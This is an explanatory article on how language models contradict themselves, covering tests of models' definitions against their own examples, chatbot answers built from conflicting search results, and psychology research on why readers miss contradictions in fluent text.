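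- **Classify:** decide whether a text is an instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions. Doctoral students in economics supplied the games. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on each label.
- **Generate:** write an instance that also meets other requirements, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
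- **Edit:** change or complete a text so that it becomes an instance of the concept, or stops being one.

After a correct definition, the models failed on about 28% of the classifications, 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the edits. Guessing gets half of the classifications right, so the researchers doubled that error rate to make 1 mean chance, and the paper reports it as 0.55. The LessWrong post fairly complains that this makes the results harder to read, but its author also halved the generation and editing figures, which the researchers had not doubled. For example, GPT-4o's generation score in game theory was 0.78, or seven failures in nine, and halving it would imply an impossible 3.5 failures.

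One model defined a slant rhyme as a pair of words that sound similar without fully rhyming, but gave "glow" and "leather" as an example. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

Other tasks were less fair. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, but some of those prompts required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses). A person who understood the idea could easily make a mistake. In one editing task, a model had to complete "Further ___" to make an anapest (two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one). Its answer, "than before", is wrong, but no completion would work because "further" begins with a stressed syllable.

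The LessWrong author wishes the researchers had also given the tasks to people. He guesses that people would fail less often than the models, which seems likely for slant rhymes but not for payoff tables.

### When a model judges its own examples

These failures could mean that a model has the wrong concept but applies it consistently. A student who thinks haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern would write 5-8-5 poems and call them haikus. Her answers would be wrong but agree with each other. A model could instead have no single concept behind its answers, so that it writes by one standard and judges by another.

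To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model each text and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. A mismatch occurs when the model labels its own example a non-example, or the reverse. One model generated "time" and "mine" as an example of a slant rhyme, then classified the pair as not a slant rhyme.

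The incoherence score is

score = 2 × mismatches / judgements.

If a model disagrees with itself 10 times in 100, its score is 2 × 10/100 = 0.20. A model that answered at random would average 50 mismatches, for a score of 1. The student with the 5-8-5 haikus is consistently wrong and would score 0, so a low score does not show that a concept is correct.

| Model | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | Overall |
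|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| o1-mini | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
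| All nine | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports a range across models of 0.02 to 0.64. The lower figure is o3-mini's score in the conference version of the paper, while the table gives 0.03. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32 of every 100 judgements, and o3-mini in one or two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance in game theory.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for much of the overall score of 0.22. The other seven models average 0.11, or about one mismatch in 18 judgements.

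DeepSeek-R1's results show why it helps to measure error and incoherence separately. Its classifications of the Reddit posts differed from the psychologists' majority 41% of the time, but it never contradicted itself about its own examples of biases. It may have a consistent concept of these biases that differs from the psychologists'. Or the posts may have been unclear, since a model asked for an example can choose an obvious case, while a post complaining about a boyfriend may not clearly show a bias.

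### Other causes of a mismatch

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain "conflicting representations of the same idea". This claim is about what produces the models' answers, and a mismatch between how a model defines a concept and how it uses it can have other causes.

A model may recognise a correct example of a concept but fail to produce one, just as a person who knows what a sonnet is can write a bad one and see that it is bad. GPT-4o's judgement of its own unrhymed poem fits this description. A model trained to reason before answering can draft an example and check it. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored low without that training, so poor drafting can't explain all the differences between models.

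Other research supports treating writing and judging as separate abilities. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models trained on invented facts showed a reliable gap between stating a fact and verifying it, but only at certain levels of exposure. The paper also cites cases where models generate better than they verify. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) trained models to make their generation and verification agree, which improved their results on category membership and other tasks. If the gap depends on how much training a model has had, it need not come from two fixed and conflicting ideas of the concept.

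A model can also go wrong when judging its own answer. In a second test, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered "third cousins", then graded this as incorrect. The answer was right because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the pair share great-great-grandparents.

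In this second test, models' grades differed from the expected grade 31% of the time, which doubles to a score of 0.62. The LessWrong author was puzzled that o3-mini scored 0.66 after doing well on its own examples. This is probably because the second test also depends on answering the questions correctly. In half of it, the model must also plant a subtle error in an answer and later catch it.

Random variation is another possible cause. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, repeated 200 similar tests five times each. On average, about 92% of a test's runs gave its most common verdict. If the other 8% were all mismatches, the score would be about 0.15. That is higher than the average for the seven more consistent models of 2025, so noise could account for most of those models' mismatches, but not for GPT-4o's score of 0.64. The comparison is rough because the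 models and prompts differed.

Newer models' results also vary between runs. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 flawed problems in three runs.

If a model calls "time" and "mine" a slant rhyme in one answer and denies it in the next, the answers contradict each other even if the difference is due to noise. But they may come from one uncertain judgement rather than two conflicting ideas of a slant rhyme.

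Ambiguous concepts are probably a smaller part of the problem. People could disagree about whether "time" and "mine" are a slant rhyme, though they reasonably fit most definitions. But the models were most consistent about psychological biases, the vaguest concepts in the study, and least consistent about game theory, where the definitions are exact. Deciding whether a payoff table fits a definition takes several numerical comparisons, and a mistake in writing or checking the table would produce a mismatch. The three models trained to reason first, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all scored below 0.10 in game theory, as one would expect if such mistakes were the main cause.

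To find out why models contradict themselves, specialists could label every example that a model rejected and repeat each judgement several times. If most of the examples were wrong, the model failed at writing, and if most were right, it failed at judging. The best evidence that a model holds two conflicting concepts would be a stable pattern, such as always writing 5-7-5 haikus but always judging haikus by 5-8-5. Models' answers do contradict each other, and those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do so too often to dismiss, but the scores are weaker evidence about why.

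### Results on newer models

There seems to be no independent replication. The closest is a study by Mancoridis and Hitzig, which shares its lead author with the original. It covers ten models and 491 concepts drawn from existing tests of general, medical and financial knowledge. In two of its 12 tests, a model writes an example or a non-example of a concept and later judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig report agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so subtracting these figures from 1 gives scores comparable to those in the original 2025 study.

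| Model | Score on its own examples | Score on its own non-examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| All ten | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The two averages in the bottom row have a mean of 0.22, the same as the overall score in 2025. The match is partly a coincidence, since the concepts and prompts changed along with the models. Each model took each test only a few dozen times, so the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on their own examples may be due to chance.

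The higher scores on non-examples may be partly due to the prompt's wording. The model must produce an "invalid example" of a concept and later judge whether the text is one. The phrase could mean something that is not an example at all, or a flawed attempt at one. Mistral Large, which rejected about 72% of its own non-examples, may have switched between these meanings.

A model that always says yes would also score differently on the 2026 test. In 2025, models judged whether a text was an instance of a concept, so such a model would have been wrong about every non-example and scored 1. In 2026 the consistent answer is always yes, so the same model would look perfectly consistent. GPT-4o had the worst score in 2025 but came close to the maximum on several of the tests in 2026. A tendency to say yes could explain this reversal, but so could the easier concepts or a newer version of the model.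 Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a tendency to endorse.

They also report that the more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This held across models (p = 0.036), but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it (p = 0.66). The result is plausible because a model that reliably applies a wrong idea will repeat the same mistake. A model that approves whatever it reads would also look consistent here and might fail to catch mistakes.

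Much of the medical result depends on one test, in which a model is asked to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and later judges whether that reasoning is incomplete. Agreement on this test was slightly below chance. The instructions include a sample of reasoning meant to be incomplete, which picks 11 from a list as the prime number because it "isn't divisible by 2 or 3". That reasoning is complete, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, although Mancoridis and Hitzig say that one would also need to rule out 5. A model that copied the sample and later called it complete would be right but would count as inconsistent.

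All ten models came out before 2026, and there seem to be no published scores for the models that have replaced them.

### A definition and its example in one explanation

Explanations often define a term and then illustrate it, so the conflict that these tests look for across separate answers can also appear within a single passage. In one published failure from 2025, a model correctly defined the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. When the researchers asked for a line that would add the effect to a Reddit post, the model wrote about feeling watched while talking, "even though I know they probably aren't". Someone who knows that others probably aren't watching is not overestimating how much those people notice.

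An explanation that gave this definition and presented this line as an example would be incoherent, because the definition, the claim that the line fits it, and what the speaker says about herself cannot all be true. The explanation would not be a blend, since its parts don't come from conflicting theories. A reader who skimmed the definition and remembered the example would learn a different concept from the one defined.

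The studies do not show how often models contradict their own definitions within one explanation, because the models defined and used each concept under separate prompts. A model that has just written a definition may follow it more closely, since the definition is then part of the text it is continuing. But it may have learned separate local rules for defining a term and for illustrating it, like those that may cause its mechanics errors. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking for a definition and an example in the same answer and having specialists judge whether the example fits the definition.

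Some evidence suggests that having the relevant fact in the same text doesn't always keep a model from contradicting it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. One described a standby component that takes over after a failure but didn't say that the primary component has to be the one that fails. The researchers suspect that models fill such gaps from their own knowledge and so fail to notice them. In other cases, the model's chain of thought mentioned a possible problem, but the model accepted the definition anyway.

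## Answers assembled from sources that disagree

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the sources it finds may contradict each other. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds documents related to the question and puts passages from them into the model's prompt. The model then writes one answer from everything in the prompt. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes of this kind.

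### Four answers from two guidelines

Suppose someone asks how much vitamin D to take, and the search returns a 2010 guideline that recommends 400 international units (IU) and a 2020 guideline that recommends 600 to 800 IU (an example from *ConflictRAG*; Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model can handle the disagreement in four ways.

| What the model does | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Reports the disagreement | "A 2010 guideline recommends 400 IU a day and a 2020 guideline recommends 600 to 800." |
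| Chooses and gives a reason | "Take 600 to 800 IU a day. An older guideline says 400, but I have followed the 2020 one." |
| Chooses silently | "Take 400 IU a day." |
| Merges the claims | "The recommended intake is 400 to 800 IU a day." |

Neither guideline supports the merged answer, which sounds like a careful summary. A dose of 500 IU falls within the answer's range but is above the older recommendation and below the newer one. The answer does not contradict itself, so a reader who sees nothing else cannot notice the problem.

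It is just as hard to spot when a model picks one side without saying so. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ConflictScore* from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. In September 2025 they asked it whether we should all get vaccinated. It retrieved reliable documents with differing views, but replied that everyone should, without mentioning exceptions such as allergies.

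A merged answer can also be incoherent. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's answer to a question about when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. The model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April 2017, then that it was released on 30 May 2017, citing a different source for each date. The user asked about one event, and the two sources give conflicting dates for it, but "premiered" and "released" make it sound like two events. Another retrieved page lists 30 May as the date of the last episode, so the second source probably gives the date the season ended instead of the date it began. Each sentence of the answer has a source, so checking them one at a time would reveal no error.

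### How often search results conflict

Liu and colleagues repeat an estimate that searches for 25% of open-domain questions (questions on any subject) return contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. The estimate comes from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), which also has Liu as first author. For that study, people read Google Search results and wrote down the different answers they found. A quarter of the questions had at least two answers, and a tenth had at least three. Answers conflicted for almost 40% of questions beginning with "how", compared with about 20% of those beginning with "who".

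The original study counted different answers, which don't always contradict each other. Cattan and colleagues found that search snippets often leave out the context that would resolve a disagreement. Snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that the years refer to different events in the company's history. Some of the 25% may likewise be conflicts that the missing context would resolve.

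### What each kind of conflict calls for

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries, each with about nine search results, and asked trained annotators to decide how the results were related. The researchers then specified what a good answer should look like in each case.

| Relation between sources | Example | What the answer should do | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without alternatives | 161 |
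| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the different views neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source | 5 |

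Complementary sources do not contradict each other. For example, King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the largest by area and Atlanta's airport has the most passengers, so either can be called the largest if the measure is specified. That leaves 182 queries, or 40%, with incompatible sources. The researchers picked queries that seemed likely to produce conflicts, so this figure does not estimate how common conflicts are.

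Six model configurations answered the queries, and a judging model decided whether each answer met the requirement. The judging model agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. When the models had to work out the type of conflict themselves, between 59% and 68% of answers met the requirement. Including the annotators' label in the prompt raised the figure by 24 percentage points on average. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, where it writes a chain of thought before answering.

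| Relation between sources | No label (%) | Model's own label (%) | Annotators' label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78 | 75 | 90 |
| Complementary information | 83 | 83 | 95 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36 | 73 | 88 |

When opinions conflicted, the model's failures were mostly answers that gave one view without mentioning the disagreement, or that mentioned several views but strongly favoured one. When the sources agreed or some were merely out of date, it often expressed doubt for no good reason. Cattan and colleagues do not report how many answers merged incompatible claims.

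Factual errors were less common. Without the label, 87% to 92% of responses to questions with a single correct answer included that answer, and the search results supported more than 90% of sentences. The answer about *Prison Break* would pass both checks.

Giving models the label improves their answers partly because it amounts to telling them what to write, since a model that knows opinions conflict hardly needs to work out that it should present several. The improvement shows that models can write the right kind of answer once someone else has identified the conflict. They are not very good at identifying it themselves, as the best model chose the correct label only 65% of the time.

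Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the experiment on 406 of the queries. Using the original answering prompt, they reported that 87.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers met the requirement without a label, compared with the original figure of 65.7% for the same model with thinking off. They attribute the difference to a more lenient judging model. With the annotators' label, their figure rose to 95.3%, and scores also improved under a second judge. When a model supplied the label, there was a small gain under one judge and none under the other. The benefit of a correct label therefore looks solid, but the percentages depend heavily on the judge.

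Newer models recognise conflicts somewhat better. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the correct label 70.0% of the time, against 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same test. Khatri and colleagues also rewrote one source for each of 96 queries whose sources had agreed, so that it gave a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these altered sets of sources as misinformation, but labelled 28% as having no conflict.

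### Trusting the wrong source

A model that notices a conflict can still choose badly. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models both written passages and entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in short form, such as "Roma – filmed in – Mexico City". They scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model leaves out correct answers or adds wrong ones. On simple questions that either source could answer alone, GPT-5.1 scored 90 when both sources were correct, 68 when the researchers falsified the passages, and 47 when they falsified the database entries.

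When asked for an immediate answer, the models tended to favour the terse database entries. Asking for step-by-step reasoning could shift them towards the passages. The test penalises a cautious answer that reports both claims, because one of them is false. Most models did better when Zhao and colleagues had them first list every candidate answer and explain what supported it, which at least makes the model write down the disagreement before it chooses.

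### Counting disputed claims

Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to measure whether an answer acknowledges conflicts between its sources. A model splits the answer into separate claims and compares each claim with every document. It labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

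count score = claims in conflict / all claims,

ratio score = average over all claims of [ contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents) ].

In the worked example, four of the answer's six claims are in conflict, so the count score is 0.67. Every claim also has at least one supporting document, so an older measure based only on support would give the answer the maximum score.

The silent answer "Take 400 IU a day" makes one claim, which one guideline supports and the other contradicts, so it gets a count score of 1 and a ratio score of 0.5. The answer that reports both guidelines can score 0, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. But this rule could also give a low score to the merged answer, "400 to 800 IU", since each guideline partly fits it. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model handled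 the conflict well. An answer that recommends 600 to 800 IU for a good reason scores badly, because the older guideline contradicts it and the method treats all sources as equally reliable.

To compare models, the researchers took 100 controversial questions with conflicting web pages and asked the models for a three-paragraph report on each subject. The prompts included no guidance about conflicts, a brief instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives, or detailed rules about attributing claims and noting disagreements. The table lists the count scores.

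| Model | No guidance | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

About half the claims were in conflict regardless of the instructions, but the ratio scores were much lower, between 0.14 and 0.19. For GPT-5.4 Mini without guidance, about 28% of the documents relevant to a disputed claim contradicted it, assuming no documents contradicted the remaining claims. The models' claims usually had more documents supporting them than contradicting them.

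The scoring may have missed an improvement, so the results don't establish that the models ignored their instructions. A report that says "A found a benefit, while B found none" acknowledges the conflict, but if the method splits that sentence in two, each half takes one side and may count as a disputed claim. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the detailed rules showed no benefit, and they call the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

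The labelling works fairly well. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether a claim was in conflict for 93% of 2,293 test items. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the reference labels. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves. One page, for instance, reported that cats may be able to read human emotions, then concluded that they cannot read minds.

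Telling a model about the conflicts can improve its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false or misleading answers from models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% correctly from search results. An instruction to weigh the evidence raised this to 86.8%, and feedback from ConflictScore raised it to 89.0%. Where ConflictScore found a conflict, the feedback corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. The other three models improved less. In one failure, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several of the retrieved pages said that chewing it was also illegal.

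### Making two statements compatible

Sometimes a model should resolve an apparent contradiction instead of reporting it. "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" seem to conflict, but both can be true if Cassie buys coffee for her colleagues. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tests whether models can find explanations that reconcile such statements.

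They used pairs of sentences from an NLI dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair. They kept 275 pairs for which "contradiction" was the most common label, though never a unanimous one. Their judging model, Gemma 4 31B, considered 195 of these contradictory, and the results cover those 195. A good explanation had to meet two conditions:

- It is effective if the first statement and the explanation together make the second statement most likely true.
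- It is coherent if it does not contradict the first statement.

An explanation is successful if it is both effective and coherent. "Cassie dislikes the taste" is coherent but not effective, because it gives her no reason to buy coffee. "Cassie now loves coffee" might explain the purchases, but it contradicts the statement that she dislikes the taste.

The latest version of the study covers 13 models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 families. The table shows five of them, with the percentage for thinking mode after the arrow.

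| Model | Coherent | Effective | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 → 80 | 73 → 79 | 62 → 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82 → 89 | 49 → 70 | 35 → 62 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 → 81 | 62 → 71 | 44 → 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82 → 81 | 57 → 62 | 46 → 47 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 66 → 66 | 38 → 58 | 18 → 33 |

Most models avoided contradicting the first statement more often than they accounted for the second. Thinking raised the success rate of all 13 models, though only barely for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also made eight of the models slightly less coherent.

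Chan and colleagues nevertheless report that longer reasoning goes with worse results. This is compatible with the table because they compared long and short chains of thought within thinking mode. Doubling the length of the output went with 44.3% lower odds of success, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 46%. The calculation adjusts for differences between models and for how many people had called each pair contradictory. That count is only a rough guide to difficulty, so harder pairs could still account for some of the effect. In some cases, though, a Qwen model found a promising explanation within the first 7% of its output and spent the rest redrafting it.

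The success rates may be too high. Two of the researchers marked 104 explanations and agreed on 79. The precision and recall they report for those 79 imply that the judging model passed 21, including nine that both researchers had rejected. The judging model was better at rejecting explanations deliberately written to sound relevant without resolving anything. It passed only 2% of those written by a model and 6% of those written by people.

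### A condition that someone can check

To reconcile two conflicting statements, an explanation must add a condition that someone can check and that removes the conflict. Smoother wording alone leaves the statements incompatible.

One pair of statements in Chan and colleagues' study is that a group cooked all its food in a single large clay pot, and that the group used multiple clay pots for cooking. GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation was that the pot wore out and was replaced several times. Both statements can then be true, because the first describes a single moment and the second a longer period. An archaeologist could test this by looking for the broken pots. Qwen3.5 9B, run without thinking, wrote that the pot was "likely a communal vessel" and that the group did not use individual pots for cooking. This only restates the first statement and makes the second harder to believe, though it sounds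 like an explanation.

The missing condition is often a date. One source reports that 258 people had visited the International Space Station and another reports 279, but the first figure is from May 2022 and the second from March 2024. For the satellite that seems to have both a zero and a nonzero net force, the missing condition is the reference frame.

For the vitamin D guidelines, "needs vary from person to person" would only smooth over the conflict, because it leaves out who needs 400 IU and who needs 600. "The 2010 figure is for infants and the 2020 figure is for adults" would remove the conflict, and a reader could check it by opening the two documents, but it might be false. A model that is good at reconciling statements can invent a condition that makes an answer coherent but wrong.

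Chan and colleagues' measures do not test for this. They score only how an explanation relates to the two statements, and the researchers expect someone to verify the explanation afterwards. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5 2B with these measures as its reward. Its accuracy on a set of murder mysteries, without thinking, rose from 38% to between 41% and 43%, but the reward did not favour true explanations over invented ones.

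A model could remove the conflict in the *Prison Break* answer by saying that 30 May was the date of the DVD release, a claim anyone could look up. But if there was no DVD release on that date, the source that gives 30 May is wrong, and the answer should leave that date out.

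## Why readers miss contradictions in fluent text

The chatbot answer about *Prison Break* gives two dates for the start of the same season within a few lines, so a reader could find the contradiction by comparing two sentences. Psychologists were studying why readers fail to make such comparisons decades before chatbots existed. In their experiments, people missed contradictions in short texts, sometimes even after a warning that there might be one.

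### Searching for a contradiction and missing it

*The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982) describes a preliminary study in which 24 people read a 1,600-word introduction to a topic in visual perception. A late passage contradicted something the earlier text implied but did not state. When asked, 92% said they were "fairly certain" or "very certain" that they understood that passage. In a second study, the researchers told readers that some versions of the text were hard to understand, and interviewed them afterwards. This time 95% were confident, and none had noticed the contradiction.

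Many of these readers may not have understood enough of the text to notice a conflict, since only 63% had felt confident about one earlier passage and 47% about another. Glenberg and colleagues accept this. They were interested in the readers who missed the contradiction but still felt they understood the text, which the researchers call the illusion of knowing.

Their main experiment made the contradictions much easier to find. The two conflicting statements were in the last two sentences of each text. The researchers told 94 psychology students that the texts could contain contradictions, asked them to look for any, and worked through two examples beforehand. Students could reread the text as often as they liked, so they did not have to rely on memory.

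Each student read three texts, one of which contained no contradiction. Half read texts of a single paragraph, and the others read the same paragraph after two introductory ones.

The researchers also varied how the last sentence presented the conflicting claim. In a text about politics, the second-to-last sentence reports that people often change which party and candidate they prefer. One version of the last sentence then explains "this stability" in voters' opinions. The word "this" presents the stability as something the reader already knows, which psychologists call given information. In the other version, confusion may discourage people from taking part in politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". Here the stability is new information, presented as a conclusion.

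| Length of text | Conflicting claim presented as | Found the contradiction | Missed it but felt they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 42 of 47 (89%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 32 of 47 (68%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Three paragraphs | Given | 30 of 47 (64%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 18 of 47 (38%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

In the hardest condition, most students missed a contradiction between neighbouring sentences even though they were looking for one. How well they felt they understood the text was also a poor guide to whether they had found it. Across all four conditions, students rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4 in 68% of the cases where they missed the contradiction and 80% of the cases where they found it.

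The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) reports growing evidence that a feeling of comprehension is often an inference, though people may think it directly reflects how much they know. A reader might infer that she understands a passage because she knows all the words and nothing stopped her, but both can be true even when its sentences contradict each other.

### Matching, adding and explaining away

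Glenberg and colleagues attribute their results to how readers connect each sentence to what came before. When a sentence presents something as given, readers look for the earlier idea it refers to. For example, someone who reads "this stability" looks back for the stability and finds changing opinions instead. Readers have nothing to look for when a sentence presents something as new, so they simply add it to what they have read.

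On this account, introductory paragraphs make contradictions harder to find because they give the reader more ideas to connect the last sentence to. Voters' confusion, for instance, fits well with the complaints about the media in the introduction. A simpler explanation is that a longer text has more pairs of sentences to compare. The one-paragraph text about politics has three sentences and therefore three pairs, while the longer version has ten sentences and 45 pairs. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

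If the account is right, it also explains how readers can miss the contradiction in the satellite explanation, "the net force is zero, and the satellite accelerates towards the Earth". The sentence presents the acceleration as new information after "and", so a reader can accept it without checking it against the claim of zero net force.

In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people short paragraphs containing contradictory statements. Many readers didn't notice the contradiction, and in a later recall test they often remembered only one of the statements, or neither. Others explained the contradiction away.

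Otero and Kintsch explained missed contradictions with the construction-integration model, a theory of reading that can be simulated on a computer. In the model, each sentence first brings many loosely related ideas to mind. Ideas that fit together then strengthen each other, and ideas that fit nothing else fade. The simulated readers missed contradictions when the model gave too much weight to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs. A strong interpretation suppresses statements that conflict with it, so the reader forgets them or reinterprets them to fit.

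A reader of the *Prison Break* answer could reconcile the contradiction by assuming that "premiered" and "released" refer to different events, probably without noticing that she had supplied the explanation herself. This habit is usually useful, because writers leave things out and choose words loosely, and a reader who stopped at every mismatch would read very slowly. A simulation that reproduces the pattern shows that readers can miss contradictions through a process that usually helps them, though it doesn't prove that human memory works this way.

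Readers can miss a contradiction even when they remember both statements. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Ellen Markman (1979) gave schoolchildren essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, and even 12-year-olds judged many of the essays comprehensible. The children could recall the information when asked, could draw the necessary inferences, and were not generally reluctant to ask questions, but they apparently did not compare the statements. Richter and Singer (2017) note evidence of related failures in adults, who often do not update their understanding of a text, or revise their own knowledge, when new information requires it.

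The children in Markman's study noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones. This suggests that the conflicts in blends are hard to notice, because they are mostly between unstated assumptions, as in the sentence about a 3% chance of being wrong. The referee of Hsu's physics paper also faced an implicit problem, since no line of the paper stated that its test measured locality.

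### When ChatGPT's explanation contradicts its answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how people use a model's answers, including answers with contradictory explanations. They call these contradictions "inconsistencies".

Researchers began a study in June 2024 by watching 16 people use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. One question was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 tasks, and participants finally agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants finally agreed with it in nine of those. They were about as confident in these nine wrong answers (6.2 out of 7 on average) as in the 33 right ones (6.0).

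The researchers then had participants repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or for reasons it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeated tasks, participants submitted the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer simply because they had received more information or had seen ChatGPT repeat its answer.

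Participants who noticed an inconsistency became more careful. One ChatGPT response contained the claims that Paris had hosted the Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice. In another task, ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008, then to 2006. The participant noticed, used three more rounds to check individual facts, and reached the right answer.

Sixteen people are too few to measure an effect, so Kim and colleagues followed up with an experiment on 308 American adults, registering its design and analysis in advance. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers prepared Theta's responses using ChatGPT and the search chatbot Perplexity. They did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links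 to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67 | 78 |
| With explanation | 78 | 83 |
| With sources | 73 | 68 |
| With both | 80 | 77 |

When participants saw no explanation or sources, they agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

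### The three contradictory explanations

Kim and colleagues did not plant any contradictions. They asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, then read the finished explanations and compared every pair of statements. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, but three of the 12 for wrong answers did:

- Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.
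- It answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.
- It answered that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas do not.

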